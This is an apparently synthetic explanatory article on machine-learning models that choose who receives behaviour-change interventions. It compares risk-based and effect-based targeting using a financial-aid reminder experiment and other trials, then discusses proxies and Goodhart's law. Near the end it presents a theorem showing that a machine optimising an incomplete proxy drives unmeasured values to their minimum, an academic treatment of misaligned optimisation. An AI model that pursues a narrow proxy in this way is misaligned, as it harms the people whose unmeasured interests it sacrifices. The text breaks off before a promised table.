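# Machine-learning models that target human behaviour change: wrong objectives, thresholds and shifting responses

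## What a behaviour-change model does and where its errors arise

A behaviour-change model is a machine-learning model whose output determines who receives an intervention meant to change their behaviour, or which intervention they receive. Colleges use such models to pick students for extra support, public employment services use them to sort job seekers for training programmes, and social media companies use them to decide which posts a user sees. Usually the model gives each person a score, and a rule turns the score into an action. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a prediction that a student will miss a deadline is useful mainly if someone acts on it and the student then meets the deadline.

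Behaviour-change interventions predate the models that now select them. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding any option or altering their economic incentives much. At first, teams in consultancies and government offices both designed the nudges and chose which one to use. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, describe how software took over the choosing. Once somebody has designed a stock of nudges, they argue, the remaining task is to select the one most likely to maximise a predetermined objective, and an algorithm can do that for each person separately and at once. One of their examples is Facebook's News Feed, which by a 2015 account used predicted interest to pick about 300 posts a day for the average user from some 1,500. Public bodies also moved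 towards algorithmic selection. The Behavioural Insights Team (2017), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", promoted machine learning as a way to find which intervention works best for whom, and pointed to its own study of student support at King's College London. Mills and Sætra hold that the people who program such a system remain responsible for it. Those people also choose the objective, and many later errors stem from that choice.

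### The intervention loop

Reminders about financial aid are a simple example. American students who receive federal aid must renew their application every year on a form called the FAFSA. At the City University of New York, the priority date was June 30, although students could still file later. In 2017 and 2018, the university and ideas42, a behavioural-design organisation, sent randomly chosen community-college students a series of texts and emails in addition to the college's usual emails. One text mentioned that many people finish the form in half an hour or less, and another gave the opening hours of a campus office with free help. The 2017 reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points on average. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the records of over 53,000 students from this experiment to study whom a college should contact if it could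 not contact everyone.

Suppose a college turned their study into a yearly routine. The routine would run as follows:

1. The college records what it knows about each student, such as age, grades and enrolment status, and whether the student filed on time in earlier years.
2. An analyst fits a model to those records. For each student the model returns a number, which might be the chance of filing without a reminder or the extra chance of filing that a reminder would bring.
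3. Staff choose whom to contact, for instance the half of the students with the highest scores.
4. The college sends its texts between March and the end of May.
5. In July the college counts who filed by June 30.
6. The analyst adds the year's results to the records and fits the model again, ready for the next spring.

The third step, choosing who receives the intervention, is clearly necessary when the intervention is an hour of an adviser's time. It also matters for texts, even though they cost very little. According to ideas42, students who keep receiving messages that don't help them might start to ignore other notices that matter.

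A college that adopts this routine has changed its policy, even if it thinks of the model as a neutral measuring tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes this its central point about automated decision systems. Past decisions and their outcomes go into the database, new models learn from it, and those models inform the next decisions. The paper also notes that some deployed systems fail to improve people's lives even though their models predict well on their training data. The record in education is mixed. A six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University found a gain of 7 percentage points in graduation rates, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none.

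### Potential outcomes and the treatment effect

The effect of a reminder on a particular student depends on whether she would file on time if the college texted her and whether she would file on time if it did not. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0), each equal to 1 if she files on time and 0 if she does not. Her treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the reminder makes her file on time, 0 if she would file on time in either case or in neither, and −1 if the reminder stops her from filing on time.

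The college sees only one of the two outcomes. A student who got the texts and filed may have been about to file anyway, and the college cannot find out from later records. This causes a problem at the fifth step of the loop. Suppose the model picks students who each have an 80 per cent chance of filing unprompted, and 82 per cent of them file after the texts. The campaign would look very successful, even though it changed the behaviour of only two students in a hundred.

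Random assignment gets round the problem for groups, though never for single people. If chance alone decides who gets the texts, the students without texts show what the others would have done. The analyst can make the same comparison among students who share certain characteristics X = x, and so estimate the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E stands for the average over all students with those characteristics. The baseline risk is a different quantity and is easier to estimate. It is the predicted chance of a bad outcome if nothing is done, which for the college is the chance that Y(0) = 0. Staff can use the baseline risk to identify students who are likely to miss the date, but they need τ(x) to identify those whom a text would help to meet it. Once the college stops randomising and texts only the students its model selects, it loses the comparison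 group it needs to keep estimating τ(x).

### Proxies and distribution shift

The college wants students to have money for the next year and to stay enrolled. Filing by June 30 is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the college optimises in place of that goal. Designers often have little choice but to use a proxy. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) explains that the true quantity may be impossible to measure directly, or may become available years too late to train a model. Proxies also tend to reflect how institutions behave, in addition to the quantity of interest. For example, admission to intensive care is an imperfect measure of how ill a COVID-19 patient is, because it also depends on how many beds are free.

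The second source of error is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines it formally as a change between training and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs, though usage of the term varies. Sometimes only the mix of people changes. If the college opens an evening programme, its students may be older than before, but a student of a given age and record still behaves much as such students always did. A harder case is a change in the link between characteristics and behaviour. If the government shortens the form, the same kind of student becomes more likely to file, and the old model underestimates that likelihood.

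Many shifts come from outside the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of population ageing. The model causes other shifts, because people respond to it or because its decisions alter the records. Suppose that first-year students tend to file late, the model flags them, and the college's texts get them to file on time. The next year's records then show first-years filing on time. An analyst who refits the model without accounting for who got texts will conclude that first-years need no help, the college will stop texting them, and they will file late again. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same problem in job centres, where a model trained on past records will probably underestimate the risk of long-term unemployment for the people who used to get priority support.

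Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying the model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from the observation that the model is rarely the only cause of shifts in real data. It represents each round of data as a combination of a response to the model and an outside change, with a weight between 0 and 1 for their relative strength. At the college, a fall in on-time filing after the model's second year could therefore have more than one explanation. Students may have grown tired of the texts, or higher rents may have pushed more of them into full-time work.

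### Optimisation bias and its three parts

In statistics and machine-learning courses, "optimisation bias" usually means the optimism that comes from picking the best of many noisy results, though the phrase has no single settled meaning. *Lecture 8*, from a University of British Columbia course, illustrates this with a test of ten questions, each with four possible answers. Random guessing gives an expected score of 25 per cent. Somebody who fills in two tests at random and keeps the better one can expect 33 per cent, and the best of ten random tests averages about 47 per cent. On new questions, the expected score is 25 per cent in every case. The bias grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the number of questions. On a test of 100 questions, the best of ten random attempts averages only about 32 per cent.

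Boulesteix (2010), in *Over-optimism in biostatistics and bioinformatics*, describes researchers who try several methods and report only the most accurate. She and a colleague shuffled the diagnoses in a colon-cancer data set so that the gene measurements could not predict them, then ran a range of standard methods. The lowest error rate among the methods had a median of 31 per cent.

Other writers use the term in ways that are not at issue here. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a flaw in a formula for training language models, which divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length and so encourages long wrong answers. The "implicit bias" of optimisation methods, the subject of *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), is also a separate matter. It is the tendency of a method to settle on one particular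 solution when many fit the training data equally well.

Here optimisation bias means the whole systematic gap between how well a choice scores on the measure that selected it and how well it serves the goal. An accounting identity splits that gap into three parts:

estimated past score − goal in use = (estimated past score − true past score) + (true past score − score in use) + (score in use − goal in use)

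The first bracket is selection error. The "true past score" is what the chosen model would have scored on unlimited data from the same past conditions, and the estimate tends to exceed it because the analyst chose the model for its high estimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) proves that a decision chosen for its low loss on a sample has, on average, a true loss at least as high as its sample loss. In *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), a cancer classifier had an estimated accuracy of 95.3 per cent at its best setting, but 92 per cent on separate test data. The second bracket is shift, whether from outside or from the model, and the third is proxy error.

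Some invented figures show how the three errors add up. The analyst estimates that the chosen rule adds 9 on-time filings for every 100 students texted. The true figure under past conditions was 7, so selection error accounts for 2. The figure falls to 4 the following spring, so shift accounts for another 3. Of those 4 students, 1 would have filed in July and received the same aid, which is a proxy error of 1. The other 3 students receive aid they would otherwise have missed, 6 fewer than the analyst's estimate of 9.

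The identity holds for any four numbers because the intermediate terms cancel, so it cannot by itself explain why a model failed. It also requires all four numbers to be in the same units. The example meets this requirement by counting each on-time filing as one student with aid secured, but subtracting a number of students from a percentage of correct predictions would be meaningless without first converting one into the other. The parts can have opposite signs, so a small total can result from two large errors that offset each other. A large gap does not always lead to a bad choice, because the best model still ranks first if the value of every candidate model is overstated by the same amount.

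The identity divides the subject a little differently from the literature. In their critique of decisions based on predictions about individuals, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list good predictions that do not lead to good decisions, targets that do not match what people care about, and distribution shift as separate shortcomings. The first two count as proxy error here, since a college that selects its model for predictive accuracy is using accuracy as a proxy for how much good its text messages do. Tal (2023) uses the term "target specification bias" for a related fault in medical software, where the designers build in a different target from the one the physician has in mind.

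### Three thresholds

The word "threshold" can refer to three different things in this loop, and they sit on different scales.

An outcome cut-off is the point on a measured scale above which a person counts as having changed. If a step counter has a daily target of 10,000, a walker who goes from 9,900 steps to 10,100 counts as a success, but one who goes from 3,000 to 8,000 does not. The college's outcome cut-off is June 30, and anyone who files by then counts.

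A response threshold is the level of motivation, pressure or help at which a person switches behaviour. A driver may keep driving to work when parking costs £5 a day and take the bus when it costs £8. Her threshold lies somewhere between those prices, but neither the car park's operator nor the bus company can observe it. Some students will file for financial aid after one text, some need an appointment at the aid office, and some will not file whatever the college sends. Athey and colleagues write of students who "just need to be 'nudged' over the finish line", which fairly describes people close to their threshold.

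A decision cut-off is the model score that triggers an intervention or a decision. A bank uses one when it texts customers about any purchase whose fraud score passes a certain level.

A student who files on July 1 has crossed her response threshold but missed the outcome cut-off, so the college will record the reminder as having failed. Another student may need only one text to act, but he gets none if his score falls just short of the decision cut-off. Staff have the most direct control over the decision cut-off, though often less than it seems. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues mention two common rules: intervene wherever the expected effect is positive, or take the top-ranked people up to a fixed number. Under the second rule, nobody sets the cut-off. If the college can pay for 1,000 appointments and the number of eligible students doubles, the score needed to get one rises, and some students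 who would have been helped the year before get no help, although nothing about them has changed.

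## Predicting who is at risk and predicting who will respond

A college with 1,000 advising appointments and 5,000 students who have not renewed their aid must decide which students to prioritize. Institutions in this position commonly use risk-based targeting, which starts with the people at highest baseline risk. Effect-based targeting starts with the people who have the largest predicted treatment effects. The two methods can produce very different rankings. In the reminder experiment at the City University of New York, contacting the students at highest risk first would have achieved less than choosing students at random.

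### Four kinds of people

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a person files by June 30, that person's two potential outcomes can combine in only four ways.

| Kind of person | Files without a reminder? | Files with a reminder? | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts anyway | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Acts only if prompted | No | Yes | +1 |
| Never acts | No | No | 0 |
| Put off by the prompt | Yes | No | −1 |

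A model of baseline risk cannot separate a student who needs one text from a student who will not file whatever the college sends, because both miss the date if the college does nothing. For any group of students:

baseline risk = share who act only if prompted + share who never act

treatment effect = share who act only if prompted − share whom the prompt puts off

The treatment effect can therefore never exceed the baseline risk, so reminders can add few filings among students who are almost certain to file. High risk leaves room for a large effect but does not guarantee one. Suppose that of 100 students who have stopped attending classes, 10 would file anyway, 10 would file only if reminded and 80 would never file. Their baseline risk is 90 per cent, and reminders add 10 filings. Of 100 part-time students, suppose 40 would file anyway, 25 would file only if reminded, 33 would never file,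 and 2 would file unless a reminder offended them. Their baseline risk is only 58 per cent, but the same reminders add 23 filings.

Nobody can observe which row a real student belongs to, and even a randomised trial can't show how many students belong in each. In 2017, 37 per cent of students who didn't get the extra reminders filed on time, compared with 43 per cent of those who did. If the reminders put nobody off, 6 per cent of students filed on time only because of them. But the figures would be the same if the reminders caused 9 per cent to file on time and 3 per cent not to.

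Some prompts put off more people than they persuade. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher studied a firm that recommended cheaper price plans to some of its customers in the hope of keeping them. Over the next three months, 6 per cent of the control group left, compared with 10 per cent of customers who got a recommendation. The campaign must have driven away at least 4 in every 100 customers who got one, and more if it also kept some who would otherwise have left.

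### Why institutions predict risk

An agency can model baseline risk without an experiment, using records from before a programme began. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) list humanitarian aid, services for homeless people and school early-warning systems among the fields that use risk-based targeting. Policymakers may favour this approach because people with poor prospects seem both to need help most and to have the most to gain. But an agency cannot tell from records of untreated people whether those with poor prospects do gain the most, because that depends on treatment effects.

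Many institutions predict the outcome from all past records, including those of people who had already received some help. Liu and colleagues observe that this is more common than predicting baseline risk in the strict sense. A score based on all records describes how people fared under the mix of programmes running at the time, and it becomes inaccurate if one of those programmes ends or expands.

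In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object as a whole to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They gathered 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including tools for hiring and lending. They raise seven objections, among them the limited accuracy of predictions about people's lives and the difficulty of contesting a score. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

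A good prediction of who is at risk may not lead to a good decision about whom to target. One student may be likely to drop out because she is about to move to another city, and another because he is failing his courses. A model could correctly give them the same risk score, but extra tutoring will do far more for him than for her.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had defended the opposite view in 2015, arguing that many policy problems require only a prediction. They compared these problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain because carrying it does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they searched for and found no problem in which a prediction alone was enough to identify the best intervention. For example, setting bail high because someone is predicted to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely, and charging more for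 a loan because the borrower is predicted to default makes repayment harder. They also concede that causal methods take considerable resources, since an experiment has to fit its setting and a lender may wait years to learn who repaid.

These arguments show that risk can be the wrong criterion, but not how often it is. Risk and treatment effect may well rise together in a particular population. Selecting people by risk score would then reach roughly the people who would benefit most, even though the score doesn't estimate treatment effect.

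### The financial-aid experiment

The reminder experiment allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. In 2017 it included 25,167 students at three community colleges, half of whom got reminders. In 2018 it included 40,638 students at five colleges, 86 per cent of whom got reminders, some of which invited a reply by text. (The two years add up to more than the 53,000 students in the whole study, presumably because some students took part twice.) All the students still had to renew their aid in February of the year they took part. The reminders raised on-time filing by an average of 12.1 percentage points in 2018, from 38 to 50 per cent, nearly double the 6.4-point rise in 2017. The standard errors, which measure sampling uncertainty, were 0.7 points for 2018 and 0.6 for 2017.

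To find out how the effect varied between students, Athey and colleagues used a method called a causal forest. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts students into cells by a series of splits, for example by age and then by grades. A tree built to predict filing would look for splits that separate students who file from students who do not. A causal tree looks for splits that make the effect of the reminder differ as much as possible between cells. The method works as follows:

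1. The algorithm draws 3,000 random samples from the data and grows a tree on each, splitting until the cells reach a minimum size.
2. For a student with characteristics x, it counts how often each student i in the data falls into the same cell as x. This count gives student i a weight, wᵢ(x).
3. It subtracts the weighted filing rate of students without reminders from the weighted filing rate of students with them.

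In symbols, with Yᵢ equal to 1 if student i filed on time:

τ̂(x) = [Σ wᵢ(x)Yᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ(x)] over students with reminders − [Σ wᵢ(x)Yᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ(x)] over students without

A further rule, called honesty, keeps each student's own outcome out of the calculation of that student's weight. Without it, a tree could form a cell around a few results that were good by chance, and these could be mistaken for a large effect.

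The estimated effects ranged from about 0 to 15 percentage points in 2017 and from about 5 to 20 in 2018. No group appeared to respond negatively. Students who had dropped out by the time of the campaign responded less than those still enrolled, although the reminders worked on some of them too. The estimates reflected real differences between students but overstated them. In a test where a slope of 1 means perfect calibration and 0 means pure noise, the slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79.

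Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the university had sent reminders to only some students. They did not need a new campaign to find out, because reminders had been assigned at random. For any rule that selects half the students, about half of those selected had already received reminders, and about half of the rest had not. The outcomes of these two groups show how the rule would have performed. The researchers used only the 2017 data, which had a large control group, and always tested a rule on students whose records they had not used to fit it.

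Without reminders, 36.5 per cent of students would have filed on time. Reminding the half with the lowest predicted chance of filing would have raised this to around 38.5 per cent, a gain less than a third as large as that from reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have brought half the full gain. Reminding the half for whom the causal forest predicted the largest effects would have raised filing to 41.2 per cent, which is about 68 per cent of the full gain (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 77).

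Sending reminders first to the students most likely to file also worked well, and it beat the causal forest when a large share of students received them. Near-certain filers have little room to improve, but only 36.5 per cent of students file unprompted, so the upper half of the ranking probably includes many whose chances are close to even. The best order put students with intermediate chances first and those with low chances last, most likely because a text is a weak push that works on people who are already close to filing.

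The rule that produced this order was also the simplest of the effect-based rules. It uses an ordinary prediction model to estimate each student's chance of filing without a reminder, and then assumes that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same factor:

log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = α(x) + βt

P is the chance of filing, α(x) is the student's starting point, and t is 1 with a reminder and 0 without. The effect of the reminder is a single number, β. If β were 0.3, a student's chance would rise from 5 to 6.6 per cent, from 50 to 57.4 per cent, or from 90 to 92.4 per cent. Reminding the half of students for whom this model predicts the largest effects would have captured about 75 per cent of the full gain, with an interval from 67 to 84.

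This model beat the causal forest because it had much less to estimate. A student's chance of filing is fairly easy to predict from past outcomes, but an effect is a small difference between two filing rates. The forest had to estimate that difference separately for every kind of student from noisy data. The simple model estimated one number for the effect and based the differences between students on their predicted baseline chance of filing. A "hybrid" version that also used the forest's estimates performed about as well or slightly worse.

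The simple model's advantage depends on the population. It did better in simulations with modest differences between students, but the causal forest did better when Athey and colleagues exaggerated those differences. Halving the sample from 22,192 students to 11,096 improved the simple model's relative performance. The simple model would also do badly if the effect of texting didn't follow the baseline chance of filing as assumed, for instance if two groups with the same chance reacted very differently.

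The experiment is good evidence that targeting the students at highest risk can fail, though the practical loss here was small. Texts cost little and seem to have harmed nobody, so the university could have sent them to everyone. The order in which students are helped matters more when a college is handing out appointments, but an appointment is much stronger help and might work for students who don't respond to a text.

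### Customers who leave and pupils who drop out

Marketing researchers had already met the problem in efforts to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. Firms usually send retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice in field experiments at a wireless provider and a membership organisation. The American Marketing Association (2019) describes the paper's central contrast as between "risk", the probability that a customer will defect, and "lift", how much the customer responds to the offer. Targeting customers by predicted churn did considerably worse than targeting them by the offer's estimated effect.

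A firm also cares how much each customer is worth. Cutting the chance of leaving by ten percentage points preserves more income if the customer spends £100 a month than if they spend £10. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the offer's effect on both churn and later income, minus the cost of the offer. In two more field experiments, this ranking produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did. Together, these results make it unlikely that the financial-aid finding is peculiar to one university, although deciding whether to keep a phone contract is quite different from deciding whether to stay in school.

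Schools have mostly relied on predictions of risk. An early-warning system uses past records to flag pupils who are likely to fail or drop out, and staff then decide what to do. Liu and colleagues report weak or absent effects in Wisconsin, based on an observational study of the state's Dropout Early Warning System by Perdomo and colleagues (2023). That study could have missed a small benefit.

Such a result has several possible explanations. The system may have flagged pupils who could not benefit from the available help, as risk-based targeting did in New York. The schools may have had no effective help to offer, or teachers may have ignored the flags. Better targeting would fix only the first problem. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen job-centre caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each job seeker based on estimated treatment effects. The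 caseworkers largely ignored it.

Other early-warning systems have done better. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. A school can notice and act on both problems within a term, whereas the causes of dropping out often build up over years. That may explain part of the difference, but risk scores can evidently do some good when paired with a useful response.

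### A comparison across five trials

Most of this evidence comes from studies of a single field, but Sharma and Wilder made the same comparison in five randomised trials of very different forms of help. For each trial, they predicted baseline risk from the control group and estimated treatment effects from the whole trial. They then compared the average benefit of choosing the same number of people by predicted risk and by estimated treatment effect. The last column below shows the results when the models had only the information that the trials had recorded about each person.

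| Trial | Help | Outcome | Effect-based against risk-based targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting the Ultra Poor, India | One-time capital grant | Household spending | No clear difference |
| National Supported Work, United States | Job training | Income in 1978 | Effect-based ahead, but within the margin of error |
| Postoperative pain | Licorice solution | Sore throat four hours after surgery | No clear difference |
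| Acupuncture | Acupuncture for chronic headache | Headache severity after a year | No clear difference |
| Project STAR, Tennessee | Classes of 13 to 17 pupils instead of 22 to 25 | Kindergarten test scores | Effect-based significantly ahead |

In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, the reverse of what happened in New York. The job-training trial did not show this pattern. The estimates were very uncertain in every trial, and the apparent benefit varied widely among people with the same baseline risk. Targeting by risk tended to do slightly better than choosing people at random, but never by a clear margin.

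To simulate a model that could estimate effects accurately, Sharma and Wilder then ranked people using the outcomes the trials had recorded for them, which no agency could know in advance. Effect-based targeting now won significantly in all five trials. Because the ranking relied on hindsight, the size of its lead is best treated as an upper limit on the gain from better data. Effect-based targeting wins when the effects can be predicted from what the agency knows about people beforehand, and only Project STAR clearly met that condition with its ordinary data.

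Few agencies can run a trial, so the researchers also simulated the bias found in everyday records. They deleted up to 40 per cent of the cases selectively, for instance by removing treated people who seemed to have gained the most. When the original effect estimates were accurate and everyone's gains counted equally, targeting on the biased estimates still did at least as well as targeting on risk in every trial. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of large, detailed data sets and that imperfect randomisation matters less. However, their deletions represent only one kind of bias. A caseworker who reserves help for people he expects to do well anyway would create the opposite bias, making the help look more effective than it is.

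### When the highest risks respond most

*Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) reports a field experiment on unemployment benefits that supports targeting by risk. The researchers worked with an agency in an American state where claimants must declare each week whether they have worked. The experiment covered 9,833 claimants and 22,457 weekly claims over three weeks in 2016. A machine-learning model scored each claim from 1 to 100 for how likely the claimant was to be hiding earnings. Claimants in the treatment group who reported no earnings saw a pop-up message when they submitted the page. One version told them that 98 or 99 out of 100 people in their county reported earnings accurately, and others mentioned audits, penalties or the harm to other unemployed people.

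Across all claimants, the messages raised the share who disclosed earnings by about half a percentage point from a base of 4.4 per cent, which was not a statistically significant effect. In the top fifth of the risk scale, 3.52 per cent disclosed earnings without a message and 7.07 per cent with one. In the top tenth, the figures were 3.37 and 8.52 per cent. Hauser and colleagues found no significant effect in any of the four lower fifths. An agency that looked only at the average would have concluded that the messages had failed.

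The contrast with the students arises largely because the two scores predicted different things. Most claimants who report no earnings have none, so they have nothing to disclose and no message should change their answer. In the table of four kinds, they are among those who never act, in this case correctly. The fraud score was designed to find the others, who had earnings but did not report them. It was also a poor guide to disclosure itself, since disclosure rates without messages were between about 3.5 and 4.8 per cent in every fifth of the scale. At the university, a low predicted chance of filing picked out many students who were unlikely to file even with a reminder. A risk score is useful for targeting when it screens out people who cannot respond, and harmful when it ranks them highest.

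The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Disclosure is only a proxy for honesty, because the agency carried out too few audits during the experiment to check individual answers. The details of the model are confidential, which makes the result hard to reproduce, and one of the three researchers worked at the consultancy Deloitte. The researchers extrapolated from three weeks of results to estimate that the messages could bring in up to $400,000 a year, but they did not allow for claimants getting used to the messages.

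### Need before responsiveness

Even with perfect estimates, an agency might choose not to help the most responsive people first. In New York, the most effective rule would have given the lowest priority to the students least likely to renew their aid. Some of these students had dropped out and may have had the most to lose. If families do not respond to low-cost help because of their difficulties, a rule that favours responsive people will repeatedly pass over them.

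There are two rather different arguments for serving need first. One is that a gain matters more when it goes to somebody who is worse off. This view still cares about treatment effects, but gives them unequal weights, so that the agency ranks people by

w(x) × τ(x)

where w(x) is larger for people with worse prospects. In the invented example above, a reminder campaign added 10 filings among students who had stopped attending and 23 among part-time students. A college would choose the first group only if it valued each of their filings at least 2.3 times as highly. The other argument holds that vulnerable people have a claim to help whether or not they benefit most from it, much as a hospital does not turn away a very sick patient because a healthier one would recover faster. No weight on outcomes fully captures that claim, and Sharma and Wilder accept that their comparison does not address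 it.

Public guidance often leaves the choice between these principles unclear. Liu and colleagues give the example of supervised release before trial in the United States. Under some guidance, courts should use the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure a defendant returns, which requires knowing what the conditions achieve. Under other guidance, scarce support should go to the people least likely to succeed. For housing, many American cities adopted a vulnerability questionnaire after the federal government required them to prioritise the people in greatest need. The questionnaire took about an hour and covered sensitive parts of a person's history, but predicting who will become homeless again is different from predicting whom a given amount of housing support will help. Liu and colleagues accept that helping the neediest can be a good reason to target by risk, but they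 want institutions to state that reason openly and debate the trade-offs.

Sharma and Wilder asked how much more weight gains for high-risk people would need before risk-based targeting did better than effect-based targeting. When the effect estimates were accurate, counting a person at the 75th percentile of risk twice as heavily as one at the 25th was not enough in any of the five trials. The ratio usually had to be about 4.5 or higher. They also tried Nash welfare, which multiplies people's outcomes together, so that doubling a poor family's income counts as much as doubling a rich one's. Effect-based targeting still generally did better by this measure, except in the Indian trial when the data were heavily biased.

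The break-even weight varies widely around the figure of 4.5. For the Indian trial, the values Sharma and Wilder report imply a weight of about 70 when they deleted 10 per cent of the data, 2.7 when they deleted 30 per cent, and no extra weight when they deleted 40 per cent. For Project STAR, no weight below their limit of 100 was ever enough. These figures all assume the simulated accuracy. With the information the trials actually collected, risk-based targeting did at least as well in the Indian and sore-throat trials even when everyone counted equally. In Project STAR, the break-even weight fell from about 12 with light bias to 1.3 with heavy bias. An agency with ordinary data may therefore lose little or nothing by putting need first, while one that can predict effects well needs a strong preference for the worst off to justify doing so.

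Athey and colleagues suggest using estimates of who responds to find the students an intervention fails to help, and then designing a better one for them. The university might text students who are close to filing and keep advisers' time for those who have dropped out, once a trial has shown that an appointment helps them.

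## When the measured behaviour stands in for the goal

Ranking people by treatment effect helps only if the effect is on the right outcome. In the New York experiment, filing by June 30 was a proxy for keeping financial aid and finishing a degree. Other behaviour-change models also rely on proxies. A fitness app can record steps but not health, and a news feed can record clicks but not whether readers were glad they clicked. A team that builds a chatbot to correct false beliefs can ask users afterwards whether they agree with it, but their answers don't measure accuracy, since people can agree with a false claim as easily as with a true one.

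Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong if taken literally, because a text that gets a student to file her form will often get her the money as well. Whether a measure fails, and how badly, depends on why it differs from the goal.

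### Three ways a measure and a goal come apart

Some measures omit part of what people value. A click shows that a headline caught a reader's interest, but not whether the article was any good. The omission does little harm until somebody tries to raise the measure. It then matters most if the counted and uncounted parts compete for the same resources. An adviser who has to get 20 forms filed a day has less time for a student who wants to change course. Neth describes a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first the target encourages useful work, but eventually the staff publish many variations of the same paper.

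Other measures can rise without the goal. A walker can add to her step count by shaking her phone. This can also happen without cheating, when a third factor produces both the measure and the goal. Suppose well-organised students tend to file early and to graduate. Early filers will then do well in the college's records, but a text that gets a disorganised student to file early does not make him organised, so it may not help him graduate. Neth notes that such correlations may vanish once someone starts optimising the measure.

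In other cases, the measure does track the goal, but only within the range already observed. Suppose an app has records only of people who walk between 3,000 and 9,000 steps a day, and that more walking improves health within this range. Those records don't show what happens to someone the app pushes to 25,000. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe a similar failure in image recognition, where a model trained on natural photographs learns to associate foliage with insects and then fails to recognise insects on other backgrounds. They argue that developers cannot tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to do harm. Their argument is theoretical and concerns very strong optimisation of general-purpose AI, so it does not show that an ordinary reminder campaign will reach that point. But a college that has always sent five texts a year cannot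 tell from its own records what effect fifty would have.

Each fault needs its own remedy. Asking readers to rate articles would capture some of what clicks miss, but asking walkers to rate their walks would not stop them from shaking their phones to add steps. An audit might catch the phone-shaking, but only data on people who walk 25,000 steps can show the effects of walking that far.

### The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell theorem

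Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically what happens when a measure omits something valued. In their model, a person wants to improve the state of the world but has to act through a machine. The state is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute the person values. The other parts of the model are as follows:

- The person's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute.
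- A shared resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, rules out some states. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and it rises with each of those.
- The machine changes the state gradually, always within the limits, and pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

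All the functions are continuous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the method the machine uses or the path it takes.

They first prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Suppose one were still above it. The machine could reduce that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

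Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the feed is optimized for a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, those two end at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The feed starts with high diversity and well-being, as they imagine a chronological or random ranking would have. Whichever pair of attributes the proxy counts, true utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level. These results are calculated from an invented formula, not measured on a real feed.

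An attribute at its lower bound is not necessarily a disaster, because the lower bound may be tolerable. The main theorem identifies when the loss can be as large as one likes. It states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
2. For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every uncounted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

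A compact set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, the first condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. It tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses.

### A two-attribute example

Neth illustrates the theorem with happiness and beauty, but the same numbers work for an imaginary fitness app. Its user values exercise, x, and rest, y, and her true utility is x + y. Time and energy limit her to

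2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

which means that each extra point of either attribute costs twice as much as the one before. Neither attribute can fall below 0. The app counts only exercise, and the user starts with 3 points of each. The table shows one path that the app could take.

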